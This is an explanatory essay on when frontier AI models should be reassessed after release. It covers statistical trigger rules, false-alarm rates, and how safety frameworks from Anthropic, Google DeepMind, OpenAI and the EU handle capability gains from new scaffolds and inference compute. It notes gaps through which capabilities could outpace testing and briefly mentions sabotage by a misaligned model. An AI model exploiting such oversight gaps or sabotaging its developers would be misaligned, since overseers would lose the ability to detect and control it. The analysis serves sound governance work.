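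Neither figure puts the model over the threshold, but the evaluators also need to know whether it could get there before anyone can respond. Suppose the next test is three months away and new safeguards would take another month. At the upper bound's pace of 10 points in six months, the model would gain 6.7 points in those four months. That is more than the 5 points remaining, so a rule based on the upper bound would require a new assessment now. At the central estimate's pace, the model would gain 4 points and still be 5 points short of the threshold.

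In general, the rule prompts an assessment if

U × (t + T + L) / t ≥ D,

where U is the upper bound of the gain so far, t the time since release, T the time until the next test, L the time needed to respond and D the original distance to the threshold. Here, 10 × (6 + 3 + 1)/6 is 16.7, which exceeds 15.

The projection assumes that gains continue at a steady pace, which is cautious if they tend to slow down. It is also too high if part of the 6 points is an elicitation gap left by the release test. However, the interval reflects only chance variation in the scaffolds the evaluators tried. A much better, untried scaffold could already have taken the model past 15 points.

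### False alarms and missed warnings

An interval of 2 to 10 points implies a standard error of about 2 points. The table leaves out the projection and shows how often three simple rules would prompt a new assessment in a single test of this precision. Only a true gain of 15 points brings the model to the threshold.

| Reassess if | True gain of 6 points | True gain of 10 points | True gain of 15 points |
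|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate reaches 15 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% |
| Upper bound reaches 15 | 0.7% | 31% | 97.5% |
| Upper bound reaches 10 | 50% | 97.5% | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who acts only when the central estimate reaches the 10-point threshold will miss half of the models that have just reached it. Acting when the upper bound reaches 10 catches nearly all of them, but also flags half of the models that have gained only 6 points.

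The best rule depends on how the harm from a missed warning compares with the harm from a false alarm. If the evaluators had no strong expectation beforehand, there is a 2.5% chance that the true gain is above the upper bound. Acting when the upper bound reaches the threshold therefore makes sense if a missed warning is 40 times as harmful as a false alarm, since 1/40 is 2.5%. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, they should act once there is a 0.1% chance that the true gain is above the threshold, which happens when the central estimate is 6.3 points below the threshold instead of 4.

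The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. Testing eight models four times a year takes 32 tests. If each test has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 20%.

The first response to an alarm should therefore require few resources, such as a larger version of the same test. Using four times as many tasks would halve the width of the interval. If the estimate in the worked example stayed at 6 points, the new interval would be 4 to 8 points, the projected upper bound would fall to 13.3 points, and the evaluators could cancel the alarm. If the alarm persisted, they would run a full assessment with more scaffolds and fine-tuning. The developer would consider new safeguards or withdrawal only after that assessment.

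Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that auditors track changes to the scaffold as well as the model. They accept that this would err towards false alarms, because new scaffolds can extend a model's abilities while bringing diminishing gains. People release new scaffolds so often that a change alone is too weak a signal to justify a full assessment, though it could prompt a quick test.

### What the current rules require

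Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets no numerical margin and no minimum elicitation effort. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, with evaluation results, safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. Released models are therefore reviewed even if nobody has retrained them. However, the policy doesn't require new tests for each report, and a new scaffold, tool or token budget doesn't bring the next report forward. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

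The previous rules were more specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required comprehensive testing of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no good way to measure those improvements. Testers had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker, and allow for techniques that a moderately resourced group might use in the following months. The original 2023 policy went further, with a sixfold buffer and 1% of compute set aside for elicitation.

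A model's inability to cause harm now matters more to the safety argument for some risks than for others. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic already commits to maintaining strong safeguards, so much of the argument depends on whether those safeguards work. For sabotage by a misaligned model, an early safety argument under the company's policy may rely heavily on limits to the model's capabilities, so later capability gains could directly undermine it.

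Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) places alert thresholds below its critical capability levels but doesn't fix the size of the margin. A model at a critical level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. In its tests, the company tries to use the scaffolds, inference compute and other aids that people are likely to combine with the model. It also aims to be conservative, since outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a dangerous capability than the company puts into testing for it.

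Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It checks later versions for material changes in capability after post-training runs, and repeats the full assessment if a change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. An outsider's new scaffold does not prompt a check. The company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that its buffer is too small. In 2024, it instead aimed to test for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

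The current framework also lets the company move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the threshold was too low, but the same company sets the threshold, judges whether it was too low and moves it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also uses capability thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, models that reach "High" need safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. OpenAI added automated tests that it can run more often, partly because its models now sometimes improve without major new training runs. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that these tests supplement less frequent, more rigorous ones, and that OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower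 bound on a model's capabilities. The thresholds describe abilities, so they don't translate into a fixed margin in points or compute.

OpenAI first concluded that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra did meet that level "with the right tools and access". In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to compute costs. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That requirement, too, covers training but not later changes in scaffolds.

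European rules cover more of the period after release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU AI Act. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the code requires them to account for inference compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under EU and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A new integration can leave the weights unchanged, so this requirement covers changes to the surrounding software more clearly than any of the other rules. It is less clear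 whether it covers a scaffold that an outsider writes without telling OpenAI.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that safety frameworks schedule reassessments around training, so a scaffold that someone rewrites between assessments goes unexamined. This criticism fits Google DeepMind's framework well, but it is less accurate for Anthropic's regular reports and OpenAI's six-monthly reviews. Those could still miss a new scaffold for months, or altogether if nobody reruns the tests.

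### The argument over training-compute thresholds

Some laws use the amount of training computation to determine which models to regulate. The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a much stricter international agreement (described by Ruiloba Portilla) that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, and require approval for training above 10²².

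Ord argues that inference scaling weakens rules based on training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times as much inference compute and perform like one trained with 10²⁷. It would fall below the EU threshold but be as capable as models well above it. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, but weaker evidence about inference alone, because DeepSeek also trained R1 to reason.

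Ruiloba Portilla replies that thresholds are still viable. At his rate of about 25 times as much inference compute for each tenfold cut in training compute, the jump in Ord's example would take about 16,000 times as much inference, which is close to Ord's own figure. The trade may take less inference than that rate implies. On GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score of 70%, about 14 times the 111,300 that the larger models needed.

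The two therefore disagree less about the rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute than about how far that substitution can continue. Ruiloba Portilla concludes from the plateaus he found that training compute still limits what longer runs can achieve. He also compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark and gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The smaller model gained more per extra token on tau2-bench.

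Ord accepts that performance often levels off and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. But he points out that developers are already doing this work, and that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. He doesn't want to abandon thresholds, because models with more training compute also benefit from longer runs and will probably remain the most capable.

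These replies support using thresholds to decide which developers deserve scrutiny, but not using them as warning indicators, because a released model's training compute stays the same however much its users improve the system around it. An attacker may also need the model to succeed at only a few tasks, and could pay for a huge increase in inference compute on each, with Ord mentioning factors as high as 100,000.

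Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models post-trained for long reasoning, though this would complicate the rules. Regulators could instead test capabilities directly with a large inference budget. He says that California's law does not allow this change but that the EU's does, because its AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

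Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call and run dangerous-capability tests at that budget. This would fix the most obvious flaw in a test with a small token limit. But a limit per call does little to limit the total reasoning of an agent that makes hundreds of calls, so the declaration should also cover the total budget per task. Developers also cannot enforce either limit on a model whose weights outsiders have downloaded.

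### Fixed margins or repeated measurement

With a fixed margin, the developer chooses a distance from the threshold before testing and treats any model within that distance as if it had already crossed. The rule is simple, outsiders can check whether the developer kept to it, and nobody has to detect each new scaffold. However, a large margin imposes safeguards or delays on models that may never become dangerous, while improvements after release may exceed a small one.

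Nobody knows how large the margin should be. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records an admission from October 2024 that the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. SaferAI's uncertain forecast of a tenfold compute-equivalent gain each year implies that a sixfold buffer would last

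log 6 / log 10 ≈ 0.78 years,

or about nine months. At the ends of the forecast's range, 4-fold and 40-fold a year, it would last about 16 months or 6 months. A single advance could also use it up at once. Epoch AI's central estimate for the gain from reasoning models was about tenfold.

Repeated measurement replaces that forecast with evidence. A model that hasn't improved can stay in use, and evaluators can notice an unexpected jump in capability. But each round takes money and skilled staff, and a tight schedule can lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic finished one round three days after its three-month deadline, and some of the evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, although this also gave outsiders more time to improve a model between tests.

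The two approaches work better together, with a margin just large enough to cover the period before the developer can respond:

margin = r × (T + L) + e.

Here r is a cautious estimate of the gain per month, T the months between tests, L the months needed to respond and e an allowance for ability that the tests missed. The worked example's upper bound of 10 points in six months gives an r of about 1.7 points per month. If L is one month and e is 3 points, testing every three months requires a margin of about 10 points, and testing every six months requires about 15. Testing every three months instead of six would therefore let the developer rely on an inability argument for a model about 5 points closer to the threshold.

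This works only if the developer can still act on the results. For a model with downloadable weights, the margin has to cover the whole period in which people might use it. At 1.7 points a month, three years of gains would add up to about 60 points, enough to take a model from zero past a 50% threshold, although gains would probably slow well before that.
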